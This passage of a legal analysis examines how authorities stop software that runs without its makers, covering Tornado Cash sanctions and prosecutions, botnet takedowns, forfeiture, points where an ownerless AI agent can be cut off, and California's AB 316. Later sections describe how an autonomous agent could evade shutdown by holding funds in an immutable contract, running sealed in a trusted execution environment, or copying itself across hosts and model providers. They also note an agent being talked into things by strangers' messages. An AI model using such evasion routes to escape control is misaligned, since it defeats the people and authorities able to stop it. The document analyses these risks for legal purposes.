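The developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash left nobody with keys to its central contracts, whereas the Ooki DAO's token holders could have used their keys to pause trading. Tornado Cash's history is the fullest test so far of what governments can do about a program that keeps running without its makers. The US Treasury tried to sanction the code and lost in court. Prosecutors in the Netherlands and the United States charged the developers and won a conviction in each country.

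### How the mixer works

Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who learns who owns an address can look up its whole history. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the federal appeals court opinion on the sanctions, explains how Tornado Cash hides the link between a sender and a recipient. A user who wants to move 100 ether privately sends it to a smart contract, called a pool, that accepts only deposits of that size. The user gets a secret code in return, and anyone who later presents the code can have 100 ether paid to a different address. Observers can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot tell which belong together, as long as enough other people use the same pool.

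A withdrawal costs a transaction fee, and sending ether to the new address to cover it would reveal the link. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and keep part of the withdrawal. Relayers must lock up some TORN, a token the developers created, to join the official list. A separate contract charges a further fee on most relayers' transactions and pays it to TORN holders who have locked their tokens to vote.

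Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first rewrite the pools. They gave up this power in 2020 through a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable. The developers then announced a DAO, whose voters can start new projects and alter some optional features but cannot change the pools.

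### Sanctions against the code

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US economic sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its list of people and organizations Americans may not deal with. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers sponsored by North Korea. The $7 billion probably covers everything that passed through the mixer, including lawful deposits, because prosecutors later accused Storm of helping to launder a little more than $1 billion.

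OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. In November it replaced this listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses, and described Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025).

When OFAC sanctions a bank customer, the bank's staff freeze the account, but the pools have no staff, so they kept accepting deposits and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The ban mattered most to people who obey US law. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Willett adds that some people might have broken the rules without doing anything, since a stranger can send coins through the mixer to any address and the recipient cannot refuse them.

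In response to the sanctions, Circle froze the dollar stablecoins held at the listed addresses and GitHub took down the project's code, but neither step stopped the pools from handling ether.

### Why the court held that nobody could own the pools

Almeida and five other users sued. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC therefore needed a foreign person or entity, some property, and an interest connecting the two. The trial court found all three. On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that the pools were not property, and did not decide the other two questions.

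The Act does not define property, so Willett used the word's ordinary meaning, something a person can own. Ownership normally includes the right to keep other people out. Since the ceremony, nobody has been able to stop anyone from using the pools, so he concluded that nobody can own them.

The Treasury relied on OFAC's own definition of property, which lists "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and services of any nature. Willett replied that everything on that list is still something a person can own. He also rejected both labels:

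- **Contracts.** A contract needs at least two parties, and there is nobody on the other side of an immutable pool. The trial judge had compared the pools with a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away.
- **Services.** He read "service" as meaning human effort, such as labour or advice. A pool involves none once it is running, so he classed it as a tool that people use to provide a service.

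The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett found that the fees came from the changeable contract that manages relayers, not from the pools. The Treasury had produced no evidence that any foreign national had locked up tokens to collect those fees.

The argument depends on a close link between owning a thing and controlling it. Willett concedes that an owner need not have complete control, but says an owner must have some. An awkward consequence of his reading is that developers can protect their code from sanctions by making sure that nobody, themselves included, can ever stop it. He acknowledges the "real-world downsides" of putting uncontrollable technology beyond OFAC's reach, but says that changing the statute is a job for Congress.

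### The delisting, and contracts that someone can change

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* notes that the Treasury presented this as its own choice and did not concede that the court had forced it. The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot because there was nothing left to decide. The plaintiffs objected that without a final judgment OFAC could simply list the mixer again. In April, a Texas federal judge gave them that judgment and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions (Keely, 2025, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*).

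OFAC (2025) kept Semenov on its sanctions list as an individual, with an address in Dubai. Sanctions against a person don't raise the question of whether code is property.

The ruling is narrow. Willett repeatedly contrasted the pools with mutable contracts, which a person or group can still alter. Because the Tornado Cash developers could disconnect a mutable contract to comply with sanctions, and its operator can make an agreement with a user, he left room for OFAC to treat such contracts as property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so his reasoning would probably not protect them.

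A smart contract's behaviour can change even when its code cannot. Katten's *Smart Contracts Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* explains that developers get around Ethereum's permanence with a proxy, a contract that passes each user's request on to a second contract. To change the service, they publish a new second contract and redirect the proxy to it. Checking whether a contract is truly immutable therefore means checking who can redirect the proxy. Some developers may not be free to give up that power, because some legislation requires a DAO's contracts to be amendable, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes.

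The Treasury could also try again with a different argument, since the court never decided whether a DAO is an "entity" that OFAC can list. A Fifth Circuit decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so another court of appeals might define property more broadly.

### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev, a Russian who lived in Amsterdam, within days of the US sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering, sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and ordered the seizure of a Porsche and cryptocurrency worth €1.9 million. The laundering involved $2.2 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

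Pertsev's defence was that he could not control what criminals did with an autonomous program. The judges answered that the mixer worked as its makers had designed it to, and that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. The presiding judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design". On this reasoning, developers are responsible for the decision to give up control of their software.

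Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case. The Fifth Circuit's ruling does little to help him because it concerns an American sanctions statute, not Dutch money laundering law.

### Storm's trial, count by count

US authorities arrested Storm, a naturalized American, in August 2023 and charged both him and Semenov. Storm's trial in New York lasted four weeks. On 6 August 2025, after five days of deliberation, the jury returned a verdict on only one of the three counts.

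| Count | Allegation | Verdict | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to launder money, by helping criminals hide more than $1 billion | None, jury deadlocked | 20 years |
| 2 | Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty | 5 years |
| 3 | Conspiracy to violate sanctions | None, jury deadlocked | 20 years |

The name of count 2 is misleading, because the federal offence covers businesses that move money they know to come from crime as well as those that lack the required licence or registration. Prosecutors dropped the allegation about registration before the trial and relied on the one about criminal money. The press release *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, accordingly describes the crime as knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado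 Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) sensibly advises developers to find out whether they need a licence, but a licence would not have been a defence to the allegation the jury heard.

Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that on count 3, prosecutors accused Storm of continuing to operate the mixer after the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. The Justice Department's announcement of the indictment, however, concerned money that the mixer moved for the Lazarus Group in the spring of 2022, before the Treasury listed Tornado Cash. The group had been under sanctions since 2019. The Fifth Circuit's decision would badly weaken count 3 if the charge rested only on Storm's conduct after August 2022. Greenbacker and colleagues also say that neither the ruling nor the delisting bears directly on the criminal cases.

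At the end of September 2025, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on count 2, his only conviction, arguing that no rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence. She heard arguments on 9 April 2026 and had not ruled when she set a date for the second trial, on counts 1 and 3. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that she chose 26 April 2027, though prosecutors had wanted October 2026. Storm is free on $2 million bail and faces up to 40 years in prison if the second jury convicts him on both counts.

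### Writing the code and running the service

Failla focused her questions at the April hearing on the difference between making software and operating it. She asked the prosecutor, Ben Arad, whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She then asked about maintaining it, and he suggested that could be a crime. Failla told him, "You were better off before you started talking." She also warned both sides not to read much into her questions.

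Prosecutors said in a filing that Storm had deployed, maintained and updated the mixer and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. These acts carry different weight because the developers controlled some parts of the service more than others.

The developers had no control over the pools after 2020, so any liability for the pools alone has to rest on what they did earlier, when they designed the pools and then removed their own power to intervene. The Dutch court convicted partly on that basis. The American prosecutors say they are not punishing Storm for that earlier conduct.

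Unlike the pools, the website was under its operators' control, and they could have closed it or refused certain customers. People with enough skill can send transactions straight to a pool, but a web page makes the mixer usable for everyone else. In theory the developers could also have disconnected the contract that manages relayers, which could still be changed. The Justice Department alleged in 2023 that the founders added a sanctions screen to the site in April 2022 so they could announce that they were complying, while agreeing in private chats that it would not work. If so, the screen is worse for Storm than having none, because it is evidence that he understood the problem. But no screen on the website could have stopped a hacker from using the pools directly, so a jury would have to decide how much a better one would have achieved.

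The prosecution's claim about fees is compatible with Willett's finding that the pools paid their creators nothing. Relayers' fees went to people who had locked up TORN, and the contract that collected them could be changed. A developer can therefore give up control of the central program and still earn money from the services around it.

Storm's lawyers rely on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in March 2026. The Court held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely for knowing about it. The provider must intend the infringement, as when it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it. Prosecutors replied that the case bears "no resemblance" to Storm's. *Cox* concerned civil liability for copyright infringement, so Failla doesn't have to apply it to a criminal conspiracy. Even if she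 did, prosecutors could argue that a mixer is tailored to hiding money. Much would then depend on how far she accepted that people such as Almeida also hide money for lawful reasons.

A recent case about an older mixer, Bitcoin Fog, raised the simpler question of who ran the service. The operator took custody of customers' bitcoin and so clearly controlled the money. *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. In Storm's case, everyone knew who the developers were, and the dispute was over what they could still control.

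### Control or sufficient influence

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, issued guidance in October 2021 on who is responsible for services that claim to be decentralized. Under this guidance, software is not itself a "virtual asset service provider", the FATF's term for businesses such as exchanges that must check their customers. But creators, owners, operators or others who keep "control or sufficient influence" over the service may be providers, even if other people play a role and parts of the process are automated.

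The guidance suggests several signs to look for:

- control or influence over the assets or over parts of the protocol
- a continuing business relationship with users, including one that runs through a smart contract or a voting system
- profit from the service
- the power to set or change its parameters.

Holding a governance token creates no duties under this test unless it gives the holder control or sufficient influence. This is more lenient towards small holders than Judge Orrick's approach to membership in the Ooki case. The FATF accepts that some arrangements may have nobody who meets the test, and suggests that a country could then require a regulated business to take part in the activity.

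If Tornado Cash consisted only of its pools, probably nobody would meet the test. The website, the TORN holdings and the contract that manages relayers make the case against the developers much stronger. Each country's regulators have considerable discretion over what counts as "sufficient", and the guidance has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law.

The test would only partly apply to AI agents. It covers people who exchange, move or hold assets as a business for others, so an agent that trades only its own money falls outside it, however much control its launcher keeps. But the test works well for finding the responsible person. It would identify Spore.fun's developers, Ayrey, and MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, who could all still intervene.

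### Protection for developers who hold no customer funds

Many software developers want a firmer rule, under which someone who never holds customers' money cannot be a money transmitter. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Emmer first introduced in 2018, would write this into US federal law. The House of Representatives included a version in the CLARITY Act, a broader crypto markets bill it passed in July 2025, and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced their own version in January 2026. Such a rule would bear on charges like Storm's count 2, but it would not settle allegations of money laundering or sanctions violations, which don't depend on the defendant being a money transmitter.

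The Justice Department has meanwhile narrowed its policy. In a 2025 memo, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the department is "not a digital assets regulator" and would not target mixers for what their end users do. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* reports that Storm now cites this memo against his prosecutors. A few weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, another department official, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. He also said the department would not approve new money-transmitting charges over truly decentralized software that only automates transactions between users and gives no third party custody and control of their assets.

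These statements have not ended Storm's case. In March 2026 Jay Clayton, then the US Attorney in Manhattan, asked for the retrial, and Crypto Valley Journal counts 66 organizations that have urged the government to drop the case. The department can defend the request, since Galeotti spoke about new cases and about developers without criminal intent. But developers can't rely on the policy as they could on a statute, because a later administration can withdraw it.

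### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

A Tornado Cash pool and an abandoned AI agent both keep working without the people who launched them. But the pool does only one thing, and Willett stresses that it begins to work when a user makes a deposit or presents a withdrawal code. A person has therefore chosen every transaction, and when the money is stolen, the main wrongdoer is the thief. An agent chooses its own steps and can cause harm that no user asked for.

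An agent's launcher would be harder to prosecute than Storm in one respect. Prosecutors could argue that Storm knew which hackers were using his service and kept running it, but a launcher who left months before an agent committed a fraud may have known nothing about it. Prosecutors would have to look at the launch, for instance whether the launcher gave the agent a criminal goal or had already seen it behave that way. The Dutch court criticized Pertsev for not building in a way to intervene when he could have, and that criticism fits such a launcher better than the American charges do. Civil claims require less proof of what the launcher knew, and California's AB 316 removes the defense that the AI acted on its own.

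A launcher who still pays for the agent's server, renews its accounts or collects its earnings is much closer to Storm's position. Each payment is a new decision to keep the agent running, and a prosecutor could ask what the launcher knew at the time.

Unlike the pool, the agent also needs a machine that somebody pays for. The pool has no running costs of its own, because users pay the fee for each transaction. In Willett's terms, the agent is more like the vending machine than like the pool, because someone can unplug it, even if that is a hosting company and not the launcher.

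His definition of property would probably not protect an agent from US sanctions, because a person can own the server and whoever holds the private key can keep others away from the money. But the Act also requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property, and there may be no such interest if nobody knows who launched the agent and its earnings go to no one. If OFAC could show that a foreign national or government launched the agent, sanctions would probably work better than they did against Tornado Cash, because American companies would have to stop selling it computing and model access, and stablecoin issuers could freeze its balance.

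An agent can still copy part of the Tornado Cash design by keeping its money in an immutable contract. Switching off its machine would then stop the agent but leave the funds in the contract. If the contract paid out to any program with the right credentials, someone with a copy of them could restart the agent on another machine with access to the same funds.

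## Botnet takedowns and seizures: stopping software whose operators are unknown

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The operators rarely use their real names, and many live in countries that won't arrest them. US authorities have therefore learned to stop the software before finding its operators, and federal judges have approved this since 2011.

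### Coreflood

Coreflood stole passwords and banking details and infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Infected computers regularly checked for instructions from command-and-control servers, the machines the criminals used to run the network. According to the Department of Justice's announcement, Coreflood kept collecting data even when the servers didn't respond, so seizing only the servers would have left it running on every infected machine.

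In April 2011 prosecutors in Connecticut seized five servers and 29 domain names that the Coreflood botnet used. They also filed a civil suit against thirteen unidentified "John Doe" defendants for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. The court issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a judge can consider the matter fully. It allowed the government to run substitute servers, which answered infected computers in the United States with a command that stopped the Coreflood software.

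Two federal statutes commonly support such a suit. Section 1345 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, lets the government ask a court to halt an ongoing fraud, and section 2521 does the same for illegal wiretapping. In a later case against a group of named men, the Department of Justice relied on both in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* and asked the judge to act before the defendants heard about the request.

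Coreflood tried to run again whenever someone restarted an infected computer, so the substitute servers had to keep repeating the stop command. In the meantime, Coreflood could not update itself, and antivirus companies could release software that recognized the latest version. According to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), daily contacts from infected computers had fallen by 22 April by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and by more than 75 per cent abroad, where the government did not send the command. Much of the decline therefore probably came from the antivirus updates. The command still helped individual victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to stop a data leak.

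The government emailed the court papers to each defendant's last known address, sent copies by courier unless it knew the postal address was false, and posted everything online. Nobody appeared in court, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the substitute server running. An FBI agent later testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 per cent and that the server had removed Coreflood from 19,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

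The method depended on a weakness in Coreflood. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that Coreflood, unlike many newer botnets, did not check whether commands came from its controllers.

### Qakbot and the KV botnet

The FBI took over the Qakbot botnet in August 2023. Qakbot spread through spam email and had infected about 700,000 computers, some 200,000 of them in the United States. Its administrators charged ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment, for access to the infected computers. Qakbot's communications were encrypted, but the FBI gained access to computers the administrators used and learned the encryption keys.

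The Department of Justice (2023) described the rest of the plan in its warrant application. Some infected computers acted as relays between the other victims' machines and a central server abroad. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands to replace part of the relays' software with a version containing a new key, locking out the administrators. The relays would then direct all traffic to an FBI server. Infected computers checked in every one to four minutes, and the FBI server would send each one a command to download an uninstaller. The uninstaller would cut the computer's link to the botnet but leave any other malware that Qakbot had delivered.

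The Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* also announced the seizure of more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

The FBI has used the same legal basis against botnets unconnected to ransoms. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, filed in Houston, concerns the KV botnet, which state-sponsored hackers had built from routers in homes and small offices. In January 2024 the department announced that it had removed the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States, but it did not announce any seizure of money.

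### One warrant for many districts

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets out which judge can issue a search warrant. Until December 2016, judges could generally authorize searches only in their own district. According to the Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*, investigators of a nationwide botnet would have to file identical applications in all 94 districts at once. Getting a warrant for a computer in an unknown place was even harder. In 2013, a Texas magistrate judge refused a remote search because the government could not establish where the target was, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*.

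The amended rule lets a judge in a district connected with the crime approve remote searches of computers outside that district if somebody has used technology to conceal where the information is, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. The Qakbot and KV applications relied on the second condition. According to a committee note published by the US Courts (2015), the amendment only settles which court may consider an application, and the constitutional requirements for a warrant still apply.

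The hacking provision would rarely fit an ownerless agent, because an agent that rents a server runs there with the server owner's consent, whereas a botnet damages computers by installing itself without permission. The provision on hidden locations is more likely to fit, for example if an agent disguises its internet traffic so that nobody can tell which country its machine is in. A warrant would make it lawful to enter the machine, but investigators would still need a technical way in.

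The amendment did not give US judges power over computers in other countries. The Qakbot warrant covered only machines in the United States, although the FBI expected infected computers around the world to download its file.

### Taking money without its owner

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property, such as money that came from a crime. The government publishes a notice, and anyone with an interest in the property can file a claim. If nobody does, the court can award the property to the government by default. The case can therefore go ahead when the owner is unknown, dead or abroad. The government has to show that the property is probably connected to a crime, but it doesn't have to convict anyone.

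In the United States, officers can seize the property first, with a warrant, so that it doesn't disappear while the case is pending. In the Qakbot investigation, the FBI asked for a warrant to empty 20 cryptocurrency wallets under both civil and criminal forfeiture laws. According to the Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), the FBI had found a file of wallet information called license.txt on an administrator's computer, in a folder normally used for Windows updates. The public copy blacks out most of the file's description, but the FBI presumably had the keys or the recovery phrases, because it planned to move the coins without help from any third party.

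One address in the file had held about 44 bitcoin, then worth about $1.1 million, untouched since October 2022. The administrators had already emptied several other addresses in June 2023 and sent most of the money to exchanges outside the United States.

Authorities don't need an agent's key to stop it from spending stablecoins. The issuer controls the smart contract that records balances and can block an address, as Circle did with the Tornado Cash addresses. An agent whose address was blocked would still have its key, but the contract would reject its payments. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires licensed issuers of payment stablecoins to have the technical ability to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

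A cryptocurrency exchange can also freeze money, as with the ransom at Bitfinex, because it usually keeps customers' coins in its own wallets and only records how much each customer is owed.

Neither kind of freeze works on bitcoin, ether or SOL in a wallet whose key only the agent holds, because no issuer can block an address and no exchange has custody of the coins. A court could rule that the government now owns them, but the ruling would not move them. The remaining option is to change the blockchain itself. Stopping a single contract in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network (Hu and Fangting, 2026, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*). The contract belonged to The DAO, an investment fund from which somebody was draining money. The people who run a blockchain are very unlikely to do that for one agent's wallet.

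Investigators can still wait for the agent to spend its cryptocurrency. If it pays for computing with ether, the blockchain publicly records the address that receives the payment. If that address belongs to a company, a court can order the company to disclose what it sold and to stop selling to the agent.

### The chokepoints of an ownerless agent

An ownerless agent depends on several businesses, and a different legal power applies to each. The table lists these powers for the United States.

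| Chokepoint | Who could receive an order | Legal power | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cloud company, or the owner of the machine | Search warrant for the machine, or an injunction | Its running program, and any memory or keys stored only there |
| Model provider | Company that runs the model, or a reseller such as OpenRouter | Injunction, but no power designed for the purpose | Its ability to plan, until it finds another model |
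| Payment token | Stablecoin issuer | Sanctions, seizure warrant or other court order | Its balance in that token |
| Exchange | Company that runs the exchange | Sanctions, seizure warrant or freezing injunction | Coins held there, and a way to sell others |
| Social-media account | The platform | Injunction, but usually only the platform's own rules | Its audience, and any income that depends on it |

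The host matters most because the agent cannot act unless its program is running. The host may also know who is paying. In the Qakbot investigation, a federal court issued a warrant under section 2703 of Title 18 that required a service provider to hand over account data. Such a warrant only provides information, so an authority that wants the machine shut down needs a separate order.

The law is less settled for model providers. A court that has already issued an injunction or a warrant might rely on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. Microsoft has relied on orders under that Act in operations against botnets, according to the Department of Justice, but a judge might hesitate to use it against a company that has only sold model access to an anonymous customer. The provider would probably close the account voluntarily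 once it learned what the agent was doing. But an agent that can switch between providers, like MJ Rathbun, would lose little if one of them closed its account.

A token freeze works only if the agent holds its money in stablecoins. After one failed payment, the agent could convert the rest of its funds to ether within minutes, so an authority would want every issuer to freeze the agent's tokens at the same time.

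An agent can trade one token for another through smart contracts without an exchange account. But a launcher who wants to spend the agent's earnings on rent or food usually has to go through an exchange that checks identities, so a legal order to the exchange may reveal who launched the agent.

An agent's social-media account is the easiest thing to take away from it, since a platform can suspend the account under its own rules without involving a court. A US judge asked to order a suspension would have to consider the First Amendment, which strongly limits orders that stop speech in advance. Suspension would hinder an agent that promotes a memecoin far more than one that trades tokens without publicity.

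The order of these steps can affect what victims recover, because switching off the host's machine may make the only copy of the wallet key inaccessible. It would be better to freeze any stablecoins, and copy the key if the machine isn't sealed, before stopping the program.

### An agent that runs its own model

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a server it rents has no model provider to cut it off. But a model good enough to run an agent needs a powerful processor, so the agent is paying a hosting company a noticeable amount. That company can end the rental even if it never asked for the customer's name.

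An agent that can move is harder to stop. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread across several companies and countries. If it starts new copies faster than hosts remove them, orders served one at a time will fail. The botnet cases suggest serving the orders at the same time, as US authorities did when they seized the five Coreflood servers on the day they switched on the substitutes. This is much harder across borders, and the Department of Justice complains of delays when it asks foreign governments for help.

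If the agent runs on a computer at its launcher's home, no hosting company is involved, but the internet provider may be able to match the agent's IP address to a household. The police would then need an ordinary search warrant.

### A sealed agent on a decentralized network

The methods that worked against botnets would mostly fail against an agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The FBI learned Qakbot's keys by getting into its administrators' computers, but nobody outside the TEE has ever had the agent's key. The protections that keep out the machine's owner would also block a remote search. The government's stop command worked on Coreflood because the program accepted instructions from any server. Strangers' messages can also fool an agent that runs on a language model, as happened with Freysa, so investigators could try to talk it into stopping, but they couldn't rely on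 that working.

The task is therefore to find the machine's owner, who can still unplug it. A decentralized market such as Akash may have a record of which machine it matched with the agent. An internet provider may then be able to identify the owner from the machine's internet address. If one company supplies most of the machines, as Phala did for Spore.fun, an order to that company would be quicker.

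If the market automatically restarts the agent elsewhere, the authority would have to reach someone who can change the market's software or block a program from it, and some markets may have no such person. Hu and Fangting expect control of agents on unstoppable infrastructure to move to services at its edge, such as websites that drop a product and stablecoin issuers that freeze its money. They call this "quarantine rather than culling", because the agent would survive with fewer ways to affect anyone. That could be acceptable if the agent's harm depended on those services, as it would in a fraud that collected payments in stablecoins.

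### A crime with no criminal

The government did not name the defendants in the Coreflood case, but it knew that people were running the botnet and had their email addresses. The Coreflood and Qakbot orders also relied on specific crimes, including wire fraud and computer fraud. An agent that is only a nuisance, or that publishes a hostile article about a volunteer, would not meet that condition.

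Even a harmful agent might not be committing wire fraud, which requires an intention to defraud. If the launcher set the agent up to cheat people, the launcher's intention meets that requirement even if nobody can find the launcher. If the agent started cheating people by itself months after its launcher died, there may be no human intention to defraud. Hu and Fangting cite work by Krook on an agent that plans a crime and hires people for separate tasks without telling them the purpose. Neither the agent nor any of the workers would meet the law's conditions for criminal responsibility.

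Civil forfeiture has the same weakness, because the property must be connected to an offence that somebody committed. A court might accept the launcher's recklessness, or a beneficiary's knowledge, as enough. For now, this requirement creates the biggest legal uncertainty in applying the botnet precedents to agents.

### Other people's machines

When a government sends commands to infected computers, it is changing machines that belong to victims. Coreflood's victims included hospitals, three airports and a police department, where a faulty command could have done real damage. The government let owners opt out, and planned to uninstall Coreflood only where the owner had agreed in writing. The FBI was less cautious with Qakbot in 2023, when it asked to remove the malware without the owners' prior consent and to wait up to thirty days after the operation before notifying them, so as not to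 warn the administrators. The owners therefore had no chance to object, though according to the application the FBI had tested its software extensively.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2016) argued that warrants of this kind violate the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe specifically the place officers will search. The Qakbot warrant described the computers by their infection and contact with the botnet. That description was precise in that only infected machines could communicate with the botnet's servers, but the judge could not know who owned the 200,000 machines or what else was on them.

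Shutting down an agent should usually affect fewer people than a botnet takedown, since an agent runs on one machine or a few. Other customers may be using the same machine, so an order should tell its owner to end the one program rather than disconnect the whole computer. A freeze can also be too broad. If an agent keeps its stablecoins in a contract shared with other people, blocking the contract's address locks up everyone's money.

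### Owners who don't appear

When nobody defends a case, the judge hears only the government's evidence, and mistakes are harder to catch. The Coreflood orders were temporary partly for this reason, and the government asked for thirty more days before a further hearing. A time limit protects owners less well when the target is an agent, because a wrongly frozen agent that rents its server by the hour could lose it, along with its only key, before anyone complained.

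Silence is also weak evidence that nobody has a claim. The launcher's heirs may not know that the agent exists, and an anonymous launcher would have to give their name to contest a forfeiture. Holders can have even less protection when a stablecoin issuer freezes their funds, because the issuer may act on a police request before any judge has considered it. The holder then has to persuade the issuer to lift the freeze or sue it.

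### Machines in other countries

About half a million of the computers infected with Qakbot were outside the United States, where the American warrant did not apply. The Justice Department named France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia as partners. It did not say whether any other country had agreed to let the FBI remove software from computers on its territory. The department had been stricter in 2011, when its servers sent no stop command to foreign machines and the FBI passed their addresses on to the police in each country.

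CDT objected in 2016 that the new Rule 41 would let investigators search computers abroad without going through the treaties countries use to share evidence. Such searches are most likely when a computer's location is hidden, since investigators may not learn which country it is in until they have accessed it. If the United States accepts these searches by its own investigators, it will find it hard to complain when foreign police search computers on American soil.

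## California's AB 316 and the person who launches an agent and leaves

Shutting an agent down or freezing its money doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. To recover their losses, victims usually have to sue a person or a company, and whoever launched the agent may argue that it acted on its own. AB 316, a California law, has barred that defense in civil cases since 1 January 2026. Older rules about carelessness, nuisance and dangerous property still determine whether someone who launched an agent and then gave up control of it owes the victim anything.

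### What AB 316 changes

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The definition of AI in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced on Public.law, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. An agent that runs on a language model easily fits. A Tornado Cash pool probably doesn't, because it applies fixed rules rather than inferring, and a simple trading bot might not fit for the same reason.

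When Assembly Member Krell introduced AB 316 in January 2025, it covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI. The Legislature later added "modified", and the Senate's amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences remain. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the final wording, under which a defendant may still dispute causation (whether the defendant's conduct led to the harm) and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm). A defendant may also present evidence of comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to other people).

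The plaintiff still has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 starts from section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. AB 316 did not change that rule. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a legal commentary, stresses that the law does not create strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. It compares the barred argument to Air Canada's unsuccessful claim that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a "separate legal entity".

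AB 316 applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI, and the past tense covers a launcher who has left. Someone who set an agent running in 2026 and lost all access a month later still "used" it, so losing access would not restore the barred defence. The maker of the agent's open-weight model "developed" AI too, so a victim who can't find the launcher might sue that company. It couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that it had no reason to foresee this use and that the launcher was at fault. If the victim finds nobody to sue, AB 316 has no effect, because it only limits what a defendant may argue.

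### The lawsuits against OpenAI

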